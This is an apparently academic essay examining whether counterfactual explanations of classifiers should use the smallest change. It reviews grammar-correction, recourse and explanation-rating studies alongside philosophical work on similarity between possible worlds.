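One short review shows why people sometimes change more than a classifier requires. The reviewer calls a film "terrible" and "pure trash", and says it left him "screwed up" 17 years later. Every method replaced the two insults. MiCE and CREST left "screwed up" unchanged, so their versions praise the film and then complain about its effects. The people changed that phrase too. This extra change increases the edit distance, but without it the review no longer makes sense as a whole. For someone revising a text, the smallest acceptable edit probably includes changes that keep the rest consistent.

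### Minimal corrections and fluent rewrites

Research on grammar correction is a useful parallel because researchers varied the instructions and then had other people judge the results. In *Reassessing the Goals of Grammatical Error Correction*, Sakaguchi, Napoles and colleagues collected corrections for about 1,300 sentences by learners of English. Three experts and 14 crowd workers wrote two kinds of correction. For one, they were to make the fewest changes that would make a sentence grammatical. For the other, they could change whatever was necessary to make it sound as if a native speaker had written it.

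One learner wrote that "social media has shorten our distance". Changing "shorten" to "shortened" is a minimal correction that fixes the grammar, but few native speakers would say "shortened our distance". The fluent version, "has shortened the distance between us", takes more edits but is much better English.

The researchers then asked crowd workers in the United States to rank the versions of 300 sentences by how grammatical they were and how well they preserved the meaning. They converted the rankings into scores, where higher is better. They counted the changes using a variant of edit distance that treats moving a phrase as a single edit.

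| Version | Changes per sentence (approximate) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, fluent | 4 | 1.16 |
| Crowd worker, fluent | 7 | 0.98 |
| Expert, minimal | 2 | 0.27 |
| Crowd worker, minimal | 2 | −0.02 |
| Original | 0 | −2.93 |

The judges clearly preferred the fluent rewrites, even though these changed at least twice as much. The crowd workers' rewrites changed far more than the experts' but scored no higher (the difference was within the margin of error), so more change was not better in itself. The judges were choosing the better sentence and were not asked which edit was smaller, so their preference is no evidence that edit distance measures size badly. It does show that people may not want the smallest edit, even when it does everything the task strictly requires.

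The experiment also shows that instructions strongly affect how much people edit. The same experts made about two changes per sentence under one instruction and four under the other, so it is risky to conclude from any single task, including correcting misread digits, that people naturally edit a little or a lot.

Two experts agreed more often when asked for minimal corrections than for fluent versions, but their minimal corrections still usually differed. They wrote identical fluent versions for 15% of the sentences and identical minimal corrections for 39%. In about half of the identical cases, both had left the sentence unchanged.

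## Whether people prefer closer counterfactuals

The judges of grammar corrections preferred rewrites that changed more than necessary. If people feel the same way about counterfactual explanations, that would cast doubt on premise 1, that an explanation should make a change people count as minimal. Most experiments on this question use tables of features instead of text, and measure distance by the number of features changed or the total size of the changes. They can test whether people want small changes, but not whether edit distance or embedding distance measures the size of a change well.

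### Ratings of explanation quality

Liedeker and colleagues compared people's ratings of 85 counterfactual explanations with seven automatic metrics. The counterfactuals were about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Each of the 167 participants rated 12 of them, and about 24 people rated each one. A table showed the original case beside the changed one, with the differences highlighted. The researchers averaged the five ratings into a quality score, which they compared with the metrics.

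Two of the metrics measure closeness. Sparsity is the number of features changed, and proximity is the sum of the absolute changes. Despite their names, both are lower when the counterfactual is closer. Across all 85 counterfactuals, the correlation of each with the quality score was below 0.1 in absolute value. Of the seven metrics, only the trust score had a correlation clearly greater than chance, at 0.31. The trust score is high when a changed case lies much nearer to training examples of its new class than to those of any other class.

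The results differed widely between datasets, which the overall figures don't show. In the mushroom dataset, several metrics, including sparsity and proximity, had moderate to strong negative correlations (from −0.38 to −0.64) with ratings of detail, satisfaction and overall quality. In the obesity dataset most of the correlations were positive, and in the heart disease dataset they were all weak.

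It is unclear whether people preferred closer counterfactuals. The researchers interpret the negative correlations in the mushroom results as a preference for fewer and smaller changes, which is correct if a higher score means a better rating. But the answers ran from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and the paper doesn't mention reversing the scale. If the researchers didn't reverse it, the correlations mean that people preferred explanations with more and larger changes.

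The average ratings suggest that they did use the numbers as they stood. Understandability had the lowest average of the five questions, at 1.87. If the scale were reversed, this would mean that participants found most of the explanations hard to understand, which seems unlikely for a table with the differences highlighted. An earlier survey by some of the same researchers also supports this reading. For *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations* (2024), Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues asked 280 people the same five questions about credit decisions. They reported percentages, so the direction is clear. About 35% found the detail sufficient when an explanation named one feature, 50% when it named two and 60% when it named three. It would be odd if more changes made mushroom explanations seem less detailed, as a reversed scale would imply.

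The trust score suggests the opposite. If nobody reversed the scale, people gave worse ratings to counterfactuals that sat more firmly in their new class, which is also odd. The researchers might have reversed the answers for the correlations but not for the table of averages. Either way, the sizes of the correlations and their variation between datasets still hold, but the study is poor evidence of whether people like or dislike small changes.

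The design also makes a weak relation more likely. All the counterfactuals came from the prototype-guided method that Delaney and colleagues tested as VLK. It already favours nearby cases, so there may have been few distant ones to compare. The 85 counterfactuals belonged to 85 different cases, so nobody compared a small change with a large change to the same mushroom, which is the choice involved in searching for a counterfactual. With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study had a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.5 or larger.

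Liedeker and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings from all 127 combinations of the seven metrics. On average, each kind of model they reported did worse than guessing the mean rating every time. The best combination explained 33% of the variation in satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, but it was the best of 127 attempts on 25 explanations, so the result was probably partly luck.

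Other surveys give mixed evidence that people prefer closer counterfactuals. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), 206 people rated counterfactuals on several qualities, and their ratings of complexity seemed unrelated to their satisfaction. In a pilot for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 63% of participants preferred counterfactuals chosen for plain proximity over those chosen by a weighted distance, and 69% preferred those chosen for sparsity over the weighted-distance ones. But each option was the closest by some measure, so the pilot is better evidence about which distance to use than about whether to minimise one.

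### Accepting a plan and acting on it

Closeness should matter more in recourse, where a person has to make the change to get a better decision, because a smaller change ought to mean less work. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested this with 362 Japanese workers who were interested in a car loan.

Participants gave 16 facts about themselves, such as their education, job title and working hours, and applied for an imaginary loan worth a third of their annual income. Two weeks later, everyone received a rejection and five plans for getting approved, each comparing the participant's profile with an "ideal" one from a pool of 3,683 real profiles. One plan had the fewest possible changes, one had the smallest total distance, and the researchers picked the other three at random. The plans therefore ranged from a single change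 to more than ten.

Participants rated on a seven-point scale how reasonable each plan was as an explanation for the rejection, and how willing they would be to carry it out. The researchers discarded plans that a participant called impossible, which left 1,738 evaluations. Distance made no difference to whether people accepted a plan as an explanation. But their willingness to act was highest for the smallest changes, fell as the distance grew and then levelled off.

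The participants' comments help to explain the difference. One person, told that a university degree instead of a junior college one would have been enough, wrote "That's it?" and rated the explanation 2 out of 7. Another, given a plan with ten changes, including a rise from employee to company president, commented that the two careers were too different and rated the explanation 7. Both participants' judgements of which changes were small seem to have matched the distance. The first rejected the explanation because the change was so small, which counts against premise 1 but not against the distance.

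That participant had good reason to be sceptical. The imaginary lender's only rule was to refuse any loan worth more than a quarter of the applicant's income. An applicant earning 6 million yen had asked for 2 million, which required an income of 8 million. The researchers gave the people in the ideal profiles a high enough income, but hid it from participants to get reactions to a wider range of changes. A degree would not have reversed the decision unless it also raised the person's income. Many of the small plans were therefore unconvincing because they did not give the real reason for the refusal. People might have been happier with an equally simple plan to raise the applicant's income by 2 million yen.

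The distance was also a crude measure of effort. It divided each change by the largest change possible for that feature, and added up the results:

| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Teleworking 2–4 hours a day instead of 0–2 | 0.17 |
| Rising from employee to section chief | 0.33 |
| Rising from employee to president | 1 |
| Buying a home instead of renting | 1 |
| Starting to use Facebook | 1 |

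Joining Facebook takes a few minutes, but by this measure it is as large a change as becoming president of the company. Willingness to act may therefore have levelled off partly because larger distances were such a poor guide to the work involved. Another possible explanation is that people stop making distinctions once a plan is hopeless. Tominaga and colleagues also found large differences between individuals, and they measured only what people said they would do.

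### Learning from the nearest change

The best evidence in favour of closeness comes from a game in Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer's *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022). Players ran a zoo for aliens and had to work out what to feed them, choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. A good diet made the pack grow and a bad one made it shrink. Everyone started with ten aliens and played 12 rounds, and the best players won a bonus.

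After every second round, players saw their last two diets, along with counterfactual diets that would have worked better. One group received the closest counterfactuals, and the other received "computationally plausible" ones, which had to be diets from the model's training data.

The players did not know the game's rule, which was that plant 2 made the pack grow only if the diet also had one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four leaves of plant 5. Suppose a player picks five leaves of plant 2, three of plant 4 and none of plant 5. The closest counterfactual could be the same diet with one leaf of plant 4 removed, which points directly to the problem of too much plant 4. If that diet is missing from the training data, a plausible counterfactual has to be some other diet, which may also change plants 1 and 3, although these have no effect.

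Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible counterfactuals to work better because they would show players typical examples of the data. After checks for careless players, 74 of the 100 recruits remained, 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, the closest group improved more over the game and had clearly larger packs in the last two rounds, by about 0.7 and 1.1 standard deviations. But the groups did not differ reliably over the game as a whole, and the researchers want a larger study to confirm the result.

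It is less clear that the closest group understood the rule better. When asked afterwards which of the five plants mattered, they classified 2.9 correctly on average, compared with 3.2 in the plausible group and 2.5 expected from guessing. The difference between the groups could easily be chance, and both groups found the feedback about equally helpful. Small corrections may have helped players improve their diets even if they couldn't say why the diets worked.

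Simple distance was well suited to this game because every change was a whole number of leaves, and players could change one plant without affecting the others. A loan applicant can't do that, because a new job may change her income, hours and address at once. Plausibility could also do little to help in this game. The researchers built their data from every possible diet and then trained the model on a sample, so a diet could be missing from the training data without being unnatural. The plausible group therefore got larger changes that were no more realistic. Plausibility might matter more where some combinations are absurd, like the grade average of 8.4 in the experiment with law students.

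### Why these outcomes are not judgements of minimality

Satisfaction, acceptance and learning do not always occur together, even for a single explanation. For example, a loan applicant may be told that she needed an income of £45,000. She may be satisfied because the explanation is clear, but reject it as a reason because she thinks her savings should have counted. Or she may accept it completely and still be unable to predict whether the model would approve a loan for her brother, who earns more but has large debts.

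To find out whether people think a change is minimal, researchers would have to ask them whether a smaller one would have been enough, or show them several changes and ask which is the smallest. Liedeker and colleagues, Tominaga and colleagues, and Kuhl and colleagues did neither. A weak correlation between distance and satisfaction could mean that people judge size differently from the distance measure, or that they judge it the same way but don't much care about it, as the "That's it?" comment suggests. The better performance in the alien game shows that small changes were useful, but nobody asked the players whether the changes looked small.

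### When a tiny change is the true account of the model

A more basic objection to premise 1 is that if changing one word or one pixel changes a model's answer, that is a fact about the model, however pointless the change looks. For example, a classifier called the warm film review negative once MiCE had lowered its rating. A search that skipped this edit for one that people found more sensible would have made the classifier look more sensible too.

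Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, ask why adversarial examples explain so little, even though searching for them is mathematically the same as searching for the closest counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues had noticed the same overlap. They suggested that adversarial examples explain little because researchers who attack classifiers tend to use distances that spread tiny changes over many pixels, and because the resulting images may not be "possible worlds".

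Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Other researchers restricted the attack to a single pixel and, in most cases, could still push an image into at least one wrong class. That change is as sparse as possible, and people can see it, but it explains nothing to them. Adversarial images can also exist in possible worlds, since some still fool a classifier after someone prints and photographs them. Browne and Swift conclude that the difference lies in what the features mean. People know what income is and why a bank might care about it, but the redness of one pixel gives them no idea why a network classifies an image as a building.

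However, a larger change can be just as correct an explanation as the smallest one. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) compares three methods for turning a handwritten 9 into an image that a network would read as a 7. The method of Wachter and colleagues returned an image that looked almost exactly like the original 9. The second image looked like an adversarial example, and the third looked much more like a real 7. The network classified each image as a 7 with high confidence, so all three correctly show what would change its answer.

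To choose between such images, Altmeyer and colleagues ask how well each one fits what the network has learned about 7s. A program starts with random noise and adjusts it repeatedly, with some randomness at each step, to raise the network's score for "7". Repeating this gives a set of images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ that represent the network's own idea of a 7. The unfaithfulness of a counterfactual *x′* is its average distance from them:

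$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(x',x_i)$$

If we use real 7s from the training data instead, the same formula measures implausibility. The two scores will be similar if the network has learned what 7s look like, but may otherwise be very different. Altmeyer and colleagues' search method still penalises distance from the original, but it also penalises images that are untypical of the new class as the network has learned it, or for which the network's prediction is uncertain. They want counterfactuals to look only as realistic as what the network has learned.

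By this definition, being nearly unchanged doesn't make the 9 more faithful. But the definition is suited to finding out what the network has learned a 7 looks like. The nearly unchanged 9 shows how small a change is enough to alter the network's classification, which a larger change can't show. So the objection to premise 1 is right if we want to know how fragile a decision is, but much weaker if we want to know which features the model generally relies on.

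The usual reply, that an explanation must also make sense to the person who receives it, is reasonable, but being easy to understand is different from being convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. It warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on it to assess a prediction that someone will reoffend. A search that hid changes that look pointless could easily produce such explanations.

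An explanation can often be both faithful and clear if it describes the change instead of just showing it. Most people learn nothing from two images of a 9 that look identical, but if they are told that the network changed its answer after an alteration too faint to see, they can easily understand this and have a good reason to distrust the answer.

Developers can also try to change the model. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) describes a method that searches for counterfactuals during training and trains the model so that its faithful counterfactuals are also realistic and possible to act on. It reuses unfinished counterfactuals as adversarial examples. This seems better than filtering out silly explanations afterwards, because the model itself should become more sensible.

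### Debugging, recourse and teaching

How much closeness matters depends on what the explanation is for, and a change that is ideal for one purpose can be useless for another. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several purposes of human explanations, including learning, checking what someone else believes, assigning blame and persuading.

In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) imagines a bank whose loan application form asks about salary, open loans and number of pets, among other things. An applicant could get her loan by earning €5,000 more a year and having one fewer open loan, or by claiming to have two more pets than she does.

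An engineer debugging the model needs to know that its decision depends on pets, a fault that the sensible counterfactual would hide. For debugging, fidelity to the model matters more than whether the change looks reasonable. The same is true for an applicant who wants to contest the decision, since a refusal that depends on pets is easy to challenge. Browne and Swift make a similar point about hiring, where a counterfactual that changes the candidate's race or gender explains the decision and also discredits it.

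The counterfactual about pets is much less useful to an applicant who wants recourse. Buying two rabbits would not make her better at repaying a loan, and the bank may fix the model before she applies again. She needs a change that takes little time, money and effort, and that would still help her application after the bank fixed the model. The car-loan study suggests that people prefer small changes when they have to make the changes themselves, but the distance would have to reflect how hard each change is for them.

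Whether closer counterfactuals are better for teaching depends on what the person is trying to learn. The closest counterfactuals helped the alien zookeepers, who were learning how a model responded to their choices. But a child learning to tell 9s from 7s would learn more from a 9 with its loop opened up to make a 7 than from a 9 with a few faint grey pixels added, even though opening the loop changes far more of the image. Freiesleben notes that an adversarial example is by definition one that the model gets wrong, and the 9 with grey pixels is still a 9 even if the network classifies it as a 7.

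## Minimal change as closeness between possible worlds

Philosophers have used the idea of minimal change to explain what makes a statement such as "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" true when nobody struck the match. Robert Stalnaker proposed an explanation in 1968 in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, and David Lewis published a similar one in 1973. Closeness between worlds is quite different from closeness between texts, and recent experiments suggest that people don't always reason about the closest world.

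### The most similar worlds

On Stalnaker's account, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if C holds in the world most similar to ours in which A is true. For example, we imagine someone striking a match and leave everything else as it was, so far as we can. The match is still dry and the room still contains oxygen, so the match lights. A world where someone had also soaked the match overnight contains a change we have no reason to make.

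The account explains why adding a detail can reverse a counterfactual. If I had struck the match, it would have lit, but if I had struck it and it had been wet, it wouldn't have. Romoli, Santorio and Wittenberg, in *Alternatives in counterfactuals*, use this example to show why minimal change appeals to people who study language. Both statements can be true because they concern different worlds. The match is dry in the closest worlds where I strike it, while the second statement concerns more distant worlds where it is wet.

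Lewis doubted that there is always a single closest world. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they might both have been French or both Italian, and neither possibility seems closer to the actual world. So for "if A were true, C would be true" to hold, Lewis required only that some world where A and C are both true is more similar to ours than any world where A is true and C is false. In most cases, this means C must be true in all the closest worlds where A is true.

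Lewis's similarity ordering ranks worlds by their closeness to ours, allowing ties, but doesn't measure how much closer one world is than another. If one edit has a distance of 2 and another a distance of 4, the first is half as far away, but Lewis's theory uses only the fact that it is closer. Squaring every distance would therefore leave the theory's verdicts unchanged. Any distance between texts gives the kind of ordering Lewis needs, but that ordering stays the same whatever we are asking, and Lewis thought the right ordering depends on context.

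McHugh and Klochowicz (2024), in *New Experimental Evidence Against the Similarity Approach to Conditionals*, discuss an example from Stalnaker that shows why. The crown jewels stand on a platform surrounded by sensors, and a cat is asleep just outside them. The alarm would wake the cat, and if the cat woke, it would walk through the sensors and set off the alarm. If the alarm had sounded, would it have woken the cat? It would, if we keep everything before the alarm as it was. But someone could reply that nobody else was there to set off the alarm, so the cat must have done it and was already awake. Each answer is reasonable, depending on which facts we keep. Lewis regarded the second kind of reasoning, which revises the past to account for the change, as legitimate but not standard.

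### Nixon and the button

Kit Fine raised the best-known objection to Lewis's theory in 1975. Most people would accept that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. In one possible world where he presses it, the missiles launch and destroy most of the world's cities. In another, a wire fails and life goes on much as before. The second world is far more similar to ours in the ordinary sense, so the theory seems to imply that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been no war.

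Lewis replied in 1979 that the theory doesn't use the ordinary sense of similarity. We should start from the counterfactuals that we accept and work out which ordering would make them true. He proposed these priorities, with the most important first:

1. Avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Make the region of space and time in which the facts match ours exactly as large as possible.
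3. Avoid small, local violations of the laws.
4. Give little or no weight to facts that match ours only approximately.

Suppose a world matches ours exactly until just before Nixon presses the button, when a tiny violation of the laws in his brain makes him do it. If the laws then hold, war follows. Preventing the war would take a second small violation, in the wire. By Lewis's priorities that gains very little, because the later world still doesn't match ours exactly. Nixon remembers pressing the button, and his fingerprint is on it. Removing every such trace would take a large and widespread violation, which is the worst kind. So the world with the war is closer to ours.

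For text, the trouble is that a distance compares two descriptions and knows nothing about what would follow from what. Take the sentence "Nixon ignored the button and no missiles flew", and two edits of it:

- Failed signal: "Nixon pressed the button and no missiles flew."
- War: "Nixon pressed the button and many missiles flew."

The version where the signal fails takes one word edit and the version with the war takes two, so edit distance counts the failed signal as closer, although Lewis's priorities reject it. This is the same mistake as keeping a story's old ending after someone has changed its beginning.

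A one-word edit can also describe almost any amount of change in the world. Replacing 5 mg with 50 mg in the hospital sentence requires only a slip by the pharmacist, although the patient may die as a result. Replacing "pharmacist" with "dinosaur" would require a different history of life on Earth.

The overdose shows that Lewis's closeness also differs from the everyday idea of a small change. Under his priorities, the world where the patient dies is close to ours because it diverges late and little is needed to bring it about, but the patient's family would not consider the difference small. Lewis designed his ordering to predict what would have happened, so anyone who uses it to measure the size of a change has to decide whether consequences count towards that size.

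### Similarity and plausibility

Lewis was writing about the truth of statements, but psychologists have since asked whether people use similarity to judge how plausible an imagined alternative is. Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard (2017), in *Counterfactual Plausibility and Comparative Similarity*, analysed data from 44 people who had each described 34 good and bad events from their own lives. A week later, the participants imagined one way each event could have gone better or worse. For example, someone who had tripped over a backpack on the way into a chemistry class might imagine jumping over it. The next day, the participants imagined each alternative again and rated it from 1 to 7 on several qualities, including its plausibility and its similarity to the actual event.

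Similarity correlated with plausibility at about 0.41 for better alternatives and 0.42 for worse ones. It correlated much more weakly with how easy the alternative was to imagine, at 0.22 and 0.15. These results support the idea that similarity matters, though similarity accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in plausibility. Each person also gave both ratings within moments of each other, so one rating may have influenced the other.

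The average ratings show a difference between similarity and plausibility that the correlations do not. When people imagined a good event going even better, they gave the alternative an average similarity of 3.99, compared with 2.72 when they imagined a good event going badly. Average plausibility was nearly the same in both cases, at 4.31 and 4.23. People seem to have counted a reversal in how the event felt as a large difference, but not as a reason to think the alternative less likely to have happened.

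De Brigard, Henne and Stanley (2021) confirmed the general relation in a much larger project, *Perceived similarity of imagined possible worlds affects judgments of counterfactual plausibility*, which reports seven studies with 6,405 participants. The more similar people thought an imagined world was to the actual one, the more plausible they found the imagined event. When people focused on the differences between the two worlds, they judged the worlds less similar and tended to find the counterfactual less plausible. Focusing on what the worlds had in common had the opposite effect.

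That second finding is a problem for any fixed measure of size, because the same alternative can seem nearer or further depending on where people look. It may also affect experiments on counterfactual explanations, which often highlight the features that changed. Highlighting helps people find a change but could also make it look bigger.

*Age-Related Differences in Semantic Counterfactual Thinking* (Ma, Huang and De Brigard, 2025) extended these results to general knowledge by having over 400 younger and older adults rate alternatives to facts about the world. Plausibility again correlated strongly with perceived similarity, and more so among the older adults. The similarity in meaning between the factual and counterfactual statements also predicted plausibility, which gives some support to comparing texts directly. Ease of imagining now looks less important, since Morales-Torres, Miceli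 and De Brigard (2026) conclude that plausibility does not depend on how difficult the mental simulation is. *Causal inference shapes counterfactual plausibility* (2023) defends a rival view, that people judge an alternative by whether small changes to the causes could have produced it.

In most of this research, the similarity measure that predicts plausibility is a human rating. The results therefore suggest that people have a usable sense of how close an alternative is, but they don't show whether edit distance or cosine similarity captures it.

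### The two-switches experiment

People might have a sense of closeness but not use it as Stalnaker and Lewis proposed. Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2018) tested this in *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals*, using a hallway light with two switches, A and B. The light is on when the switches are both up or both down, and off otherwise. Both are currently up, so the light is on.

Participants saw a wiring diagram and judged one of five statements as true, false or indeterminate. The researchers kept only people who also recognised that the light would not be off if both switches were down. That excluded 38% of the responses and left 1,425.

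| If … | … the light would be | True | False | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch A was down | off | 66% | 2% | 32% |
| Switch B was down | off | 65% | 3% | 32% |
| Switch A or switch B was down | off | 69% | 4% | 27% |
| The switches were not both up | off | 22% | 37% | 41% |
| The switches were not both up | on | 22% | 32% | 47% |

The low figure in the fourth row is the problem for similarity. The switches can fail to be both up in three ways: A alone is down, B alone is down, or both are down. The light is off in the first two cases and on in the third. The first statement in the table is true only if the world with only A down is closer to ours than the world with both down. The second is true only if the world with only B down is also closer than the world with both down. If both statements are true, the closest worlds in which the switches are not both up have only one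 switch down. The light is off in those worlds, so the fourth statement has to be true as well.

This argument works whatever makes one world closer than another. Fine assumed in his objection that a world without a nuclear war is more similar to ours than a world with one, and Lewis could answer by choosing a different ordering. A different ordering doesn't help here, because every ordering that makes the first two statements true also makes the fourth true.

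Differences between people's orderings might explain this result, since each participant judged only one of the five statements. But the figures limit this explanation. About 34% of people did not accept the first statement and 35% did not accept the second, so at least 31% should accept both. All of them should then accept the fourth statement, but only 22% of participants did. That gap is fairly small and could partly be chance. But it would be this small only if the people with doubts about switch A were almost entirely different from those with doubts about switch B, which is unlikely.

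People seem to have understood the wording of the fourth statement. In a follow-up, Ciardelli and colleagues changed the circuit so that the light was on only if both switches were up, and this time 85% accepted that the light would be off if the switches were not both up. People apparently rejected the statement in the original circuit because they considered the case with both switches down.

Ciardelli and colleagues propose replacing minimal change with a division between background and foreground. We hold background facts fixed and let foreground facts change freely. If we suppose that A is down, B's position is in the background, so B stays up. If we suppose that the switches are not both up, both positions are in the foreground, so we consider every way of changing them. People instead treat the third statement, with "or", as two suppositions and check each switch in turn.

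A defender of similarity could say that the ordering shifts from one statement to the next, since Lewis always allowed it to depend on context. The researchers reply that the third and fourth statements mention the same switches, so it's unclear why only one of them would shift the ordering. And if any statement could have its own ordering, no set of answers could count against the theory.

### Negation, riflemen and a concert

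Romoli and colleagues ran four experiments with a simpler scenario and added a task in which people chose the picture that matched a supposition. They found the same differences as Ciardelli and colleagues but attribute them to the word "not". Even a supposition about a single object drew different answers when it contained an explicit negation. On their account, a negation brings to mind several alternatives, which partly depend on the question under discussion. People can then reject the statement about the switches because it fails for one of those alternatives, so their rejection is consistent with the idea of a closest world.

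The case against similarity depends on people accepting the statements about single switches and rejecting the one about both. Ciardelli and colleagues had worded the first two with "down" and the fourth with "not both up". If "not" changes the answers by itself, that comparison isn't quite fair. An early version of the work, *Fixing de Morgan's Laws in Counterfactuals* (2019), concludes that the evidence does not encourage rejecting similarity. Ciardelli and colleagues had also tried "not up" for the single switches, and most people still accepted those statements, but they had to discard 72% of the responses in that follow-up.

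Romoli and colleagues also try to explain a result by Schulz that seems even harder to reconcile with minimal change. In her version of the circuit, switch A is up, switch B is down and the power has failed. Participants judged whether it was true that the light would still be off if the power was working and the switches were not both up. The switches are already not both up, so the smallest change is to restore only the power, which would leave the light off. But 59% rated the statement false and only 26% true. Merely mentioning the switches seems to have made people imagine moving them.

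Lassiter, in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, accepts that the switches are a problem for similarity, but argues that the proposed replacement allows too much to change. If 90,000 fans attended a Rolling Stones concert, it seems plainly true that there would still have been a lot of people there if not all of them had come. But if the supposition puts every fan's attendance in question, we would have to consider an empty stadium, and the statement would not be true.

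His solution is to weight each way of making the supposition true by its probability. In another of his examples, a colonel orders two riflemen to shoot a prisoner, both fire and the prisoner dies. Would the prisoner still have died if they hadn't both fired? Suppose each rifle has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the other. The relative weights are:

$$\text{one particular rifle fails: } 0.01\times0.99=0.0099 \qquad \text{both fail: } 0.01\times0.01=0.0001$$

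Either rifle could be the one that fails, so the total probability of at least one failure is 0.0199, and the case where both fail accounts for about 0.5% of that. The prisoner would almost certainly still have died. But the story about the switches gives no reason to think both being down is unlikely. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, the three ways for them not to both be up each get a third of the weight, so it makes sense to hesitate.

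The examples rest on Lassiter's own sense of what sounds true, and he admits that the case with two riflemen isn't fully convincing. Still, the proposal explains why counting the changes often works. When several changes are independent and each is unlikely, a case with fewer of them is more probable. Counting becomes unreliable when the changes are likely or tend to happen together.

### A rule that every ordering obeys

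McHugh and Klochowicz avoided both the word "not" and the comparison between different people. They tested a rule called reciprocity, which has three premises and a conclusion:

- If A were true, B would be true.
- If B were true, A would be true.
- If A were true, C would be true.
- Therefore, if B were true, C would be true.

Any similarity ordering makes this rule valid. By the first premise, the closest A-worlds are also B-worlds, and by the second, the closest B-worlds are also A-worlds. Neither group can be closer than the other, so they contain the same worlds. If C is true in one group, it must be true in the other.

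In one of their three scenarios, two switches, A and B, can each be up, in the middle or down. The up and middle positions lie in a shaded area. The light is on if A is in the middle and B is anywhere in the shaded area. A is in the middle and B is down, so the light is off. If B were in the shaded area, the light would be on, and both switches would be in the shaded area because A is there already. Conversely, if both were in the shaded area, B would be. By reciprocity, the light would therefore also be on if both switches were in the shaded area. But on hearing "both", a person may wonder whether A would have moved up, which would leave the light off.

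Eighty native English speakers judged all the statements in all three scenarios; the other two, about candy and playing cards, had the same logical structure. Participants called each premise true in about 94% of cases, but the conclusion in only 68%. In 28% of the cases where someone accepted all three premises, they did not accept the conclusion. Half of the 78 people in the main analysis did this at least once while getting the control questions right.

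The result is harder to explain away than the one with two switches, because the same people accepted the premises and rejected the conclusion. Romoli and colleagues' account of "not" doesn't obviously apply either, since none of these statements contains the word. Even the division between background and foreground fails to predict the result. It implies that A's position should stay fixed, because it is already compatible with both switches being in the shaded area, and so everyone should accept the conclusion. McHugh and Klochowicz suggest instead that people vary whatever they take the supposition to be about. On their account, some people take "both switches" to be about A as well as B, and others think only of B, which has to move.

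These experiments bear on edit distance and embedding distance because any fixed distance from the original produces an ordering, and so satisfies reciprocity. If people violate reciprocity, no single distance can always pick out the cases they consider. But half of the participants never violated it in this way, and most answers were compatible with a similarity ordering. The experiments also used suppositions that leave something open, whereas an applicant whose bank tells her exactly which change would have got her the loan has far fewer alternatives to consider.

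### Hájek's case against "most similar"

Alan Hájek used to accept the similarity account but now rejects it completely. In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, he argues that the word "most" in "most similar" causes as much trouble as "similar". He says any account based only on the top-ranked worlds will leave out others that should count, no matter how the worlds are ranked.

If a fair coin was never tossed, an ordering might still, for whatever reason, put the worlds where it lands heads closer than those where it lands tails. The account then implies that the coin would have landed heads if tossed. But it would have had an even chance of landing tails, so we aren't justified in saying that. Another example is the claim that if we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy. Rome may well be closer for a European traveller, in which case the account makes the claim true. Hájek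 and nearly everyone he has asked think it is false, because Baghdad isn't in Italy.

People do seem to ignore the less likely option in some cases. During the Second World War, Spain was friendlier to the Axis than to the Allies, so someone could reasonably say that if Spain had joined the Axis or the Allies, it would have joined the Axis. Hájek replies that this statement itself rules out joining the Allies as a real possibility, whereas being in Baghdad remains one. That is a fair answer, but his evidence about Rome and Baghdad comes from informal questioning, which is much weaker evidence than the experiments with switches.

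Another of Hájek's objections applies directly to the search for a nearest input. Suppose that we rank worlds by how close a person's height is to their actual height. Then if Hájek were at least seven feet tall, he would be exactly seven feet tall, which is absurdly specific. A search for the nearest counterfactual has the same problem because it stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary. For the loan applicant, the result is that she needed to earn exactly £45,000. This figure is useful as an explanation because it tells her where the threshold lies, but it is no better than Hájek's exact height as a guess about what she would be earning if she had qualified.

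Hájek would rather base counterfactuals on chance, so that the truth of "if A, then C" depends on how likely C was given A. He regards most counterfactuals as predictions from an imagined starting point, and we don't normally predict the future by looking for the outcome most like the present. His proposal, like Lassiter's, allows a less similar case to matter if it was likely enough.

### Whether people share one ranking

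The argument against simple distances assumed that people share a stable ranking of changes by size. In most of the switch experiments, participants judged whether statements were true, not which change was bigger, so the results don't directly refute that assumption. A participant who considers the case with both switches down may still agree that moving two switches is a bigger change than moving one. The participants' answers suggest that people don't always consider only the smallest change, even when it is obvious which change is smallest.

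The assumption looks weaker if it means that people use a single ranking for every question. De Brigard and colleagues changed how similar an alternative seemed by directing people's attention, and participants in the reciprocity experiment disagreed about whether to keep switch A where it was. It is still plausible, though, that people largely agree on which change is smallest once they agree on what is in question and what should stay fixed. Nearly everyone in the reciprocity experiment left A alone when the supposition mentioned only B.

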